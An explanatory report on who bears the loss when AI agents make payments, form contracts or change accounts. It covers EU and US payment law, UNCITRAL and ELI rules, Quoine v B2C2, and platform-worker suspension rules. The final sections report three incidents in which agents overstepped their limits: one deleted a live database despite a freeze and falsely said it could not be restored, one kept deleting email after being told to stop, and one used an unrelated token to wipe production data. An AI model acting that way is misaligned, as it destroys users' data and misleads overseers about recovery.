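1. **Approval before payment.** The user checks the amount and the recipient, and no money moves until they agree.
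2. **Cancellation before execution.** The user withdraws an order that the bank hasn't yet carried out.
3. **Recall or refund.** The bank asks the recipient's bank to return the money, or repays its own customer.
4. **A claim against whoever was enriched.** The user demands the money from the recipient, in court if necessary.

Approval takes a few seconds, while a lawsuit over €400 can easily cost more than €400.

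### When a payment becomes final in the EU

Under Article 80 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payer can't cancel an ordinary bank transfer once the bank has received the order, or a card payment once they have given the shop their consent. They can cancel a direct debit or a transfer scheduled for a later date up to the end of the business day before the agreed date. After these deadlines, they need the bank's agreement to cancel, and for card payments and direct debits they also need the recipient's.

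Instant transfers, which banks in the euro area have had to offer since October 2025, arrive within ten seconds and leave almost no time to cancel. Banks must first check that the recipient's name matches the account number, which catches a misdirected payment but not one that goes to the seller the agent chose. Customers can also set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per payment. This limit is more useful for someone with an agent because it works even while they are asleep.

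The customer's right to a refund depends on whether the payment was authorised. If it wasn't, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, provided the customer reports it without undue delay and within 13 months. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a stolen card, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

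Authorised payments are usually final. The main exception is the direct debit. Under the standard euro scheme for consumers, a customer can reclaim a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. PSD2 also allows a refund of some other payments that the recipient initiates, such as a card charge, if the payer didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected.

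A Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a third directive will replace PSD2, but neither was law when last reported. The Council adopted both on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but the Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The regulation will start to apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, an Italian wire report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, so PSD2 will govern payments until about the middle of 2028.

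Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says that the new regulation requires real-time monitoring of instant transfers and links refunds to failures to monitor. This should help against fraud, but a fraud monitor may not flag an agent that buys the wrong camera from an honest shop.

### Is an agent's mistake an authorised payment?

Suppose Sofia, who lives in Spain, connects an agent to her card and tells it to buy a camera for no more than €200. It buys one for €300. The agent had access to the card, but Sofia never wanted that purchase.

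Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Sofia can argue that she consented to spend only €200, and that under Article 72 a record of someone using the card correctly doesn't necessarily prove consent. The bank can answer that she chose to give the agent her card, that the bank received consent in the agreed form, and that it couldn't see a limit she had typed into a chat window.

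The directive doesn't settle this. The bank's argument seems stronger if the user deliberately gave the agent access and the bank didn't know about the €200 limit. It would be much weaker if the bank had a record of the limit and let €300 through.

The problem arises less often when a human has to approve each payment. EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer gives two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval is tied to the amount and recipient. If Sofia approved a €300 payment on her phone without reading the screen, she still authorised it.

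A company might try to avoid this step by treating the agent's purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), the category for charges a business collects without the customer present, such as a monthly subscription. Berryman argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026) that under the Council's text, a purchase doesn't qualify if the agent made it because the customer asked. Charges under a standing mandate given to the merchant itself would still qualify. Sofia could let one shop charge her regularly, but she couldn't use this exception to let an agent buy from any shop it finds.

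#### The American rule on borrowed cards

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, while credit cards have separate rules. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or password, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card or password to a relative or co-worker is therefore fully liable if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

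Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify, but this probably doesn't help the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer started the transfer herself. If the company running the agent counts as the person, the consumer gave that company access and the company exceeded its authority. A consumer whose agent has been hijacked by a criminal has a better claim, since she never gave the criminal access.

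The exclusion ends when the consumer notifies the bank, so anyone who wants to stop an agent from paying should switch the agent off and also tell the bank. To stop a scheduled recurring payment, they generally have to notify the bank at least three business days ahead.

Congress has been considering who is responsible for payments made by AI agents. The issue came up at a hearing in early September, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). In December, House members pressed witnesses on who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that FIS, a payment technology company, advised them to look to existing payment rules.

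Existing rules do cover this situation, but they were written for people who lend someone their bank card. A woman who lends her card to her brother has some idea of his character, and she can ask him to repay her if he overspends. An AI agent has no money to repay its user with, and the user has little basis for predicting how it will behave.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an alternative from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who would divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent. Each party's share would depend on how well they could have prevented the harm and whether they have the resources to repair it. Sofia could have set a limit on her card. The supplier could have tested whether its agent keeps to a budget, and only the supplier can fix the fault for everyone. The bank could have blocked a payment over the limit, but only if someone had told it the limit.

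### Recording what the user allowed

Several payment companies are trying to make the user's instructions visible to everyone who handles the payment. EMVCo, the standards body owned by the big card networks, is developing a way for card companies, banks and shops to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that these businesses don't routinely exchange this information today.

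Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a mandate for specific goods at a specific price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign a mandate with conditions the agent must meet, such as a maximum price. In a dispute, the bank and the shop can compare the purchase with what the user signed.

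Stripe, a payments company that worked with OpenAI on a rival protocol, restricts the agent more. The agent gets a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, and never has the card number.

A record mainly helps to settle a dispute after the money has gone, while a limit on the token can stop the payment. A signed mandate can also hurt the user. If Sofia signs one for "a good camera" without a price, the shop can use it as proof that she authorised the €300. A payment system can enforce a number, a date or a named shop, but it can't enforce "good value", so any condition the user cares about should be in a form that the bank or card company can check.

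The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans to develop a framework for AI agents in finance. It would cover agents' identity, the authority users delegate to them, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). For users, the most valuable result would be a rule that a payment outside a recorded limit is unauthorised. Banks would then have a reason to offer such limits and enforce them.

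### Is the user bound by the agent's contract?

Getting money back from a bank doesn't cancel the purchase. If the contract is valid, the shop can still demand the price, so Sofia also needs to know whether the agent's order bound her.

The lack of human review isn't normally a defence against a contract made by automated systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that under section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract isn't invalid solely because no natural person reviewed what the systems did. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act similarly recognises contracts between two computer programs. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says 49 states have adopted it.

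Section 10 of that Act lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly report the mistake, follow the other party's reasonable instructions to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't exclude this protection by contract.

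A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page is therefore protected. If the shopper's own agent orders 11, section 10 doesn't clearly help, because the shopper made no mistake in dealing with the shop's system. The shopper would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Section 10 also covers parties who agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can escape an error the other would have caught by following it. *Authenticated Delegation* compares its proposed chain of digital credentials to such a procedure.

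#### The UNCITRAL model law

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it.

Article 7 attributes a system's action by whatever method the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system to carry it out. According to the official guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person can't avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected. But attribution only identifies the person behind the action, and other law determines what they owe.

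Article 8, which countries can leave out, deals with surprises. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, a seller can't rely on the agent's action if both of these conditions hold:

- The user couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose Sofia's agent orders 100 identical cameras for delivery to her flat. She couldn't reasonably have expected that, and the shop should suspect a mistake, so the shop probably couldn't hold her to the order. But if the agent buys one camera for €300, the shop has no reason to think anything is wrong. Article 8 therefore protects well against absurd errors but only weakly against ordinary ones, which are likely to be far more common.

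The guide applies Article 8 whether the agent is working as designed or has a programming error. This is better for users than the fault condition in Australian migration law, because nobody has to prove that the program malfunctioned.

#### The European Law Institute's rules for digital assistants

The European Law Institute (ELI) is an independent body that drafts proposals for European law. Its members adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules, which are also only proposals, cover the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier and contracts the assistant helps to make.

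The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes the main provisions, including Article 6, which is meant to keep the consumer in control. Suppliers must use either a confirmation model or an objection model, or allow consumers to opt out entirely. Under a confirmation model, the user must approve a purchase before the assistant makes it, while under an objection model the purchase goes ahead unless the user objects in time. An objection model suits a weekly grocery order, but it doesn't protect users from an expensive or unusual purchase if they don't read the message about it.

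A power to deactivate an assistant also has to cover its payments. Switching off the app doesn't cancel orders the assistant has already placed, and a shop may still hold a card number or direct debit mandate that the assistant gave it. The assistant's supplier could make the off switch cancel its payment credentials and show the user every outstanding order and mandate.

Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions bind the consumer if they depart from reasonable expectations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this is fair to traders. The concern is reasonable, since a shop that filled an ordinary order could lose the sale because of software it had nothing to do with. The shop's objection would be stronger if the consumer could recover from the supplier instead, but Tang also thought some of the suppliers' liabilities might be too heavy. Dirk Staudenmayer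 of the European Commission warned that some provisions may go too far and hold back innovation.

#### Terms that businesses can adopt now

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft clauses that two businesses, or a platform and its users, could put in their contracts without waiting for legislation. The May 2026 draft was prepared with UNCITRAL, and the ELI had not approved it.

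The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action that falls outside limits in the contract, one that the parties couldn't reasonably have expected, or one that departs from settings the user chose in accordance with the contract.

Suppose a factory's agent orders 5,000 bolts instead of 500. If the contract caps orders at 1,000, the first definition clearly covers the mistake, and the supplier could have spotted it. The third definition may cover it too, but the supplier may be unable to see the factory's settings and may already have shipped the bolts.

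There are also four options for what happens after an unexpected outcome. The simplest releases the user from it. Under the second, the user can object promptly, and both sides then review the action together and may agree to drop it. Under the third, the user can choose to accept the result, but must give prompt notice if they don't want to be bound. Under the fourth, the user must give prompt notice and is bound if they don't.

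The last option, with a cap written into the contract, looks best for most businesses. The supplier can check an order against the cap and doesn't have to worry for months that the factory will reject it. Without the notice rule, a buyer could keep quiet while prices rose and reject the order only if they fell.

### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on automated contracts that go wrong is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). It concerned a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore that reversed trades it thought were obviously mistaken.

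Quoine ran the exchange and also traded on it, placing about 98% of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for Ether, a cryptocurrency that traded against Bitcoin. The existing orders gradually ran out.

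By 19 April, so few orders were left that Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay Ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

The best price available came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written a program that set prices from the orders on the exchange. The program needed a price even when there were no orders, so Boonen had given it a backup of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

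B2C2's program sold about 309 Ether in 13 trades at or just below the backup price, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for Ether worth around 12 Bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and reversed the transfers, and B2C2 sued.

#### Why the exchange couldn't reverse the trades

Quoine's user agreement described a filled order as "irreversible". The exchange cited a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel a transaction that took effect at an "aberrant value". The trial judge held that this statement wasn't part of the contract. Although Quoine was technically able to reverse the trades, the Court of Appeal agreed that no term gave it the legal right to do so.

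The exchange also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. Contract law sometimes releases a mistaken party if the other side knew about the mistake. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The four judges in the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output), so his knowledge was the best guide to what B2C2 knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer. The programmer also had to have acted to take advantage of that mistake. The relevant period ran from the writing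 of the program until the contract was made.

Boonen didn't meet that test. The trial judge had found that he chose the backup price mainly to keep the program running and never seriously expected anyone to trade at it. He didn't know about Quoine's fault until afterwards. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, rather than about the terms of the trades.

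Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He reasoned that an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades and their circumstances would have realised at once that a price 250 times the market rate was a fundamental error. In his view, B2C2 shouldn't keep a windfall just because it had left the trading to a computer.

The Court of Appeal rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine held the Bitcoin on trust for it. The trial judge had also refused to order Quoine to hand over the Bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. That left the amount of damages to be decided.

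#### What the two tests would mean for AI agents

The majority's approach is reasonable for a program whose author chose the price, but much harder to apply to an AI agent. Nobody at the company that built Sofia's agent thought about a €300 camera, and a court looking for the programmer's knowledge in such cases would nearly always find none. A seller's agent could then keep the benefit of almost any error by a buyer's agent, however obvious.

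Mance's test would still work, because it depends on the trade and its circumstances. Its weakness is uncertainty, since sellers need to know when a sale is safe. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but honest traders might disagree about a price 30% above it. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law is somewhat closer to Mance's approach because it covers what the other party should have known. A country that enacts it would need to clarify whether "should have known" means what a person would have known if they had been watching.

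### Exchanges that can cancel trades

Stock exchanges avoid much of this argument by agreeing in advance on a power to cancel trades. EU law requires regulated markets to be able to cancel, change or correct trades in exceptional cases. US exchanges have rules for "clearly erroneous" trades, with thresholds based on how far the price was from a reference price. In normal trading hours, the usual threshold ranges from 10% for shares priced at up to US$25 to 3% for those above US$50. Automatic price limits now prevent many such trades.

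A trader who wants a trade cancelled normally has to ask within 30 minutes, and an exchange official decides. The exchange doesn't need to know what either side's programmer intended. Everyone who trades there has accepted the rule and can calculate when a trade is at risk of cancellation. The rule still leaves many painful losses in place. After Knight Capital's trading failure, for example, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

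B2C2's trades would have been far beyond any of these thresholds. But Quoine discovered them a day later, which could have been too late to meet the deadline. US exchanges can also act on their own initiative, generally no later than the start of trading the next day, but a cryptocurrency exchange never closes, so it has no daily start of trading to use as a cutoff. A platform for AI agents should set its deadline based on how quickly someone will notice an error.

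Such a platform could copy the rest of the model quite easily. For example, it could let either side cancel within 24 hours if an agent paid more than twice the average price for the same product. This rule works for standard goods with a known price, but it would be much harder to apply to a painting or a consultant's advice.

### Stopping a smart contract

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. It can keep paying after everyone involved wants it to stop, unless its author included a way to stop it.

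Article 36 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires a way to end or interrupt a smart contract's operation safely, including internal functions that can reset or stop it, particularly to avoid further accidental transactions. The duty falls on the company that sells an application using smart contracts or, if there is no seller, on whoever deploys them for others as part of their business.

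But the article covers only smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* points out. It would apply to a contract that releases a factory's machine data in return for payment, but not to one that only sends tokens for an AI agent. It prevents future transactions but doesn't reverse completed ones.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would delete even this limited rule, Article 36, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update*. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supports the deletion on the grounds that the provision is impracticable. The proposal was still under negotiation in early December 2026, so Article 36 remained in force.

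The rule is worth keeping, although the criticism has merit. Many people use smart contracts so that nobody can interfere with them, and whoever holds the stop function can misuse it or have it stolen. But a stop function is much harder to abuse if, say, two of three named people must agree to use it, and without one, nobody can stop a faulty program from emptying an account. Developers can include one whether or not the law requires it.

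### An agent that spends €1,000

Sofia's €200 camera can now go wrong in four ways at once. One Monday, while she is at work, her agent does the following:

- It pays an online shop €300 by card for a new camera.
- It sends €400 by instant transfer to a private seller for a lens.
- It signs her up for photo-editing software, with a direct debit of €50 due the next Monday.
- It sends €250 in a crypto token to an anonymous seller for a set of digital images.

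She finds out that evening. The sellers are all honest, none knows about her instructions, and none wants to return the money.

| Payment | Who could stop it, and until when | Who can recover it, and until when | Who bears the loss if it was authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, €300 | Sofia or her bank, until the shop has consent to charge the card | Sofia, by cancelling the purchase within 14 days of delivery | The shop refunds her, though she may pay for return postage |
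| Instant transfer, €400 | Sofia, by setting a limit beforehand; nobody once the bank has the order | Her bank can ask for it back, generally for up to 13 months, but the seller can refuse | Sofia |
| Direct debit, €50 | Sofia, until the end of Friday | Sofia, from her bank, within eight weeks of the debit | Nobody, if she also cancels the subscription in time |
| Crypto token, €250 | Sofia, until the transfer is signed and sent | Only the recipient can return it, unless a court can identify and reach them | Sofia |

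Sofia can recover the card payment because EU consumers can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days for any reason, so she doesn't need to prove that the agent made a mistake. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a function for cancelling. If the agent had booked a hotel for a particular weekend, the right to cancel wouldn't have applied, and she would probably have lost the €300 as well.

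The right to cancel doesn't cover the lens, because the seller isn't a business. Sofia could claim that the seller has been unjustly enriched, but a valid contract usually defeats that claim, as it did in Quoine. The seller saw an ordinary offer at an ordinary price and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

She should stop the direct debit by the end of Friday and cancel the subscription separately. If she only blocks the payment, the software company can still bill her. She has 14 days to cancel, though she may owe a small amount for the days she had the service if it started at her request.

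Most payment rules don't cover the token. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* explains that the only crypto-asset payments the PSR will cover are some of those made in e-money tokens. These tokens are designed to keep the value of an official currency and, according to Freshfields, can count as both crypto-assets and funds. If Sofia's agent had used one, she might have had some protection under payment law, and the issuer might have been able to freeze the tokens. Nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer of an ordinary token.

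If all four payments count as authorised, Sofia gets back €350 and loses €650. If the agent acted without authorisation, her bank must refund the card payment, the transfer and any direct debit already taken, up to €750 in total, and she loses only the €250 token. The €400 difference comes entirely from the instant transfer and depends on whether her instruction to the agent limited her consent.

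Even if the payments were unauthorised, the bank could also argue that Sofia was grossly negligent in giving the agent her passwords and codes, which PSD2 requires customers to keep safe. She would be in a better position if the agent had used a licensed payment service, which connects to a bank account with the customer's consent and is responsible for its own part in the payment.

Sofia may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, under its contract or national law, if the agent ignored a clear €200 limit. She will have to check the terms for exclusions and decide whether €650 is worth the effort. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses like hers.

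She could have avoided most of the loss by taking a few minutes to set limits beforehand. With a daily limit of €100 on instant transfers, the bank would have rejected the €400 payment, and with only €50 in the token wallet, the agent couldn't have sent €250. The agent could then have made at most €150 in unrecoverable payments through those two routes that day.

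## When an AI agent changes accounts or permissions

Sofia could have capped her loss because a bank can limit the amount paid. Access to an account is harder to cap. A system that suspends a courier's account can end their income without moving any money, and an agent that shares the wrong folder can expose a company's records to a stranger. EU law now regulates account suspensions in some detail, at least for people who find work through apps. Operators of agents that use access rights on someone's behalf mostly have voluntary frameworks and their own technical controls.

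### Account decisions that need a human

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. They cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, so somewhat under one in six of all respondents had lost access without having done anything wrong. A campaigning organisation's survey in one American state can't establish the rate in Europe, but it suggests that a check before suspension would catch many mistakes.

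The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm (Article 10(5)). The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees, and it applies to work in the EU wherever the platform is based.

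Article 10(5) of the EU Platform Work Directive is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets an operator automate a significant decision if a contract requires it or the person consents. The directive has no such exceptions for account decisions, so Uber's automatic deactivations would breach it even if the drivers had agreed to them.

The directive's introductory text defines a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including their access to assignments. A platform therefore can't avoid the rule by leaving an account open but offering the worker no jobs. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 case in which a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. Such a system would arguably restrict accounts under the directive, even though it never suspends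 anyone.

Platforms can still automate other decisions that hurt workers, such as a refusal to pay for a job. For those, the directive requires a written explanation and a right to review, but it doesn't require a human to make the initial decision.

There is also no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that a driver has threatened them, the platform needs someone awake who can suspend the account. The cost of keeping a few trained people on duty overnight is reasonable for a large company, but a small delivery firm may find it expensive.

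The directive doesn't define how much thought a human decision requires, so a platform could pay someone to click "confirm" on 500 suspensions a day. Article 10(2) makes this harder to defend. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems effectively, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The article doesn't specify grounds for an override, so staff don't have to prove a software fault first. It also protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing this work. That protection is unusual and valuable, because an employee who keeps reinstating drivers takes up the company's time and may annoy its fraud team.

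But workers may never reach those employees. The directive separately gives each worker a contact person who can discuss the reasons for a decision. That person needs enough authority to explain it, but the text doesn't clearly require that they be able to change it. A national law could require the contact person either to have override authority or to pass a disputed case to someone who does.

### Deadlines for review and repair

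The directive requires platforms to tell workers the grounds for suspension by their first working day. A platform that suspends someone must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. According to Xinhua, the deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority complained that Uber had deactivated drivers "without warning". The directive would have entitled those drivers to reasons, though not necessarily to advance notice.

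The worker, or a representative acting for them, can ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", or offer adequate compensation if it can't.

These two deadlines are poorly coordinated. Suppose a platform suspends Luca, a courier, on 1 March, and he asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but on the natural reading its deadline for correcting the suspension is 15 March, so it could miss that deadline while still properly considering his request. A platform might argue that "the decision" means the outcome of the review, which would give it until early April. Member states can give workers stronger protection than the directive, so a national law could require correction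 on the day the platform finds the mistake, and in any case by the deadline for its reply.

Correction is available on narrower grounds than an override, because the decision must have infringed the worker's rights. If the platform suspended Luca over another courier's missed deliveries, he can rely on his data protection right to accurate records. If it suspended him for a week over one late delivery, and its published rules allowed that, the decision is harsh but may not infringe any right. The oversight staff could still override it, but Luca might not be able to insist that they do.

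The directive doesn't require the platform to restore the account during the review. If Luca gets it back after two weeks, he has still lost two weeks' earnings. Reinstatement doesn't replace them, though the platform may argue that it has corrected the decision and owes nothing more. Article 18 also supports his claim, because it requires member states to ensure a right to redress for infringements, including adequate compensation.

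Article 11, which contains the rights to reasons, review and correction, doesn't apply to workers who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on platforms. Business users, who can include self-employed people selling services to consumers, have to use that regulation's complaint procedure instead. Article 10 still applies to them, so a human has to decide whether to suspend them.

Platforms must also evaluate the overall effect of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with the workers' representatives taking part. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or find that decisions infringed workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean modifying the system or no longer using it.

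### Countries that have passed the law

National laws to put the directive into effect were due by 2 December 2026. All but four member states missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report of the same count, names the four and gives details of the others. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three, which did not include Lithuania.

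| Position at the start of December 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Passed the required law | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Met parts of the directive | Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden |
| Already had laws giving platform workers employment status | Cyprus, Malta |
| Had finished consultations or published plans | About ten others |
| Had published no draft law | Eight, including Germany and Denmark |

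A law can pass before it takes effect. Lithuania's changes start in January, according to the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio*, so a Lithuanian courier suspended this week may not be able to use them. Slovakia's law was in parliament in September, according to Teraz.sk's *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia* (2026), and Logistikauudised's *Tööõiguse ekspert* (2026) covered the passage of Estonia's Platform Work Act in late November. Anyone relying on one of these laws should check when it starts and whether it copies the directive's awkward deadlines.

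In a country that hasn't transposed the directive into national law, a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company. A driver in Germany can ask a court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive, and can still use Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission has urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). If they don't, the EU's Court of Justice can fine them, though the money doesn't go to suspended drivers. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive on whistleblowers late.

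Stawiska adds that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections. The directive expressly forbids using it to reduce workers' existing rights.

### Accounts on social networks and marketplaces

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, may cover users whose accounts a platform suspends. If a platform removes a user's post or suspends their account because it considers their content illegal or against its terms, the user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform can't decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

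The DSA therefore lets a computer suspend an account and requires human involvement only if the user complains. This rule is easier to justify for a social network than for a courier's app, because large networks remove enormous numbers of posts and many suspended users lose no income. But a photographer who gets all her bookings through a social network may depend on her account as much as Luca depends on his.

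Article 20 is also looser about what the human has to do. "Supervision" could mean one employee overseeing software that drafts thousands of replies, although a platform whose staff never looked at individual complaints would struggle to show that it hadn't decided them by automated means alone. Platforms must handle complaints in a timely way, but the article sets no fixed deadline. If a complaint contains enough evidence that the decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

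The DSA exempts most small companies from these rules. Article 20 covers suspensions based on the user's content, so it may not help someone locked out over an unpaid bill or a suspicious login.

### How an agent gets access, and what revocation leaves behind

An agent can change someone's accounts only because a person or company has given it access. The simplest way to give access is to share a credential, such as a password. The service then usually can't distinguish the agent from the user, and the user can't cut off the agent without changing their own password.

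A scoped token, which gives an agent only specific permissions, is safer. Suppose a lawyer wants an agent to organise her calendar. She signs in to the calendar service, which shows her the permissions the agent is requesting. If she agrees, the service issues the agent a token limited to those permissions, perhaps to read and add appointments but not delete them. The token often lasts about an hour, and the agent uses a second token to renew it.

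Companies also assign roles, which are named bundles of permissions such as "payroll clerk". Roles are convenient, but they tend to include more permissions than a task needs. An agent that only has to check one payslip may also get permission to change everyone's salary.

An AI agent can keep its access for a while after a user revokes it. Many services check only that the agent's access token is genuine and hasn't expired, not whether the user has since revoked it. If a user revokes access at 2:05 and the current token expires at 3:00, the agent may be able to keep working for 55 minutes. A company that needs an immediate stop has to use tokens that last a few minutes, or services that check every request against a list of revoked tokens.

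Revoking a token also does not undo what the agent did with it. Suppose an agent with broad access copies a client list, shares a folder with a contractor, schedules a nightly data export and creates a second access key for itself. Its user then revokes the original token. The contractor can still open the folder, the export may still run, the second key still works, and the copied client list remains where the agent put it. To deal with these changes, the user needs a record of everything the agent created, shared or changed.

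That record is much more useful if it separates the agent's actions from the user's. Estonia's government has approved the creation of a code for AI agents, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The code is meant to show whether a person or their agent took an action, and to link the agent's actions to a specific person. The plan has been criticized, but the basic idea is sound because an operator can then shut out an agent without locking out its user.

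### Three agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and the restore worked.

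The user's freeze on changes failed because it was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered was also dangerous, since a less stubborn user might have given up or overwritten the data. A user should find out from the service itself whether an action is reversible, not from the agent that took it.

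In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software shortened its record of the conversation and dropped the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued when she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer hosting it and end the program.

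Yue saved the rest of her inbox, but it isn't clear how many of the deleted emails she got back. She had no stop control outside the conversation that she could reach from her phone. A token that let the agent read emails but not delete them would have prevented the deletions, and the agent could still have suggested which emails to delete.

The fastest of the three incidents happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume contained both PocketOS's live data and the backups, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

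PocketOS had created the token to manage website addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The newest backup stored elsewhere was about three months old, so Crane's customers had to start rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data from its own disaster backups and changed the deletion function so that deletions no longer took effect immediately.

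No human could have stopped that deletion after it began. A narrower token would have blocked it, and a separate backup or a delay would have made it easy to undo. These three people wrote publicly about what happened to them, so their cases aren't evidence of how often agents destroy data. But Lemkin and Yue had both given clear instructions, so better instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

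### Sorting actions before the agent takes them

An operator should decide which actions an agent may take alone based on how hard each would be to undo. Renaming a file is reversible if the system keeps the old name and anyone can restore it in a few seconds. Changing 300 employees' permissions is reversible with more work, because someone has to find the old settings and check what people did in the meantime. Sending confidential records to a stranger is irreversible.

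The agent can take reversible actions without asking if the system logs them. For actions that are hard to undo, the operator can set a limit, such as ten permission changes an hour, or a delay during which someone can object. A human should approve each irreversible action.

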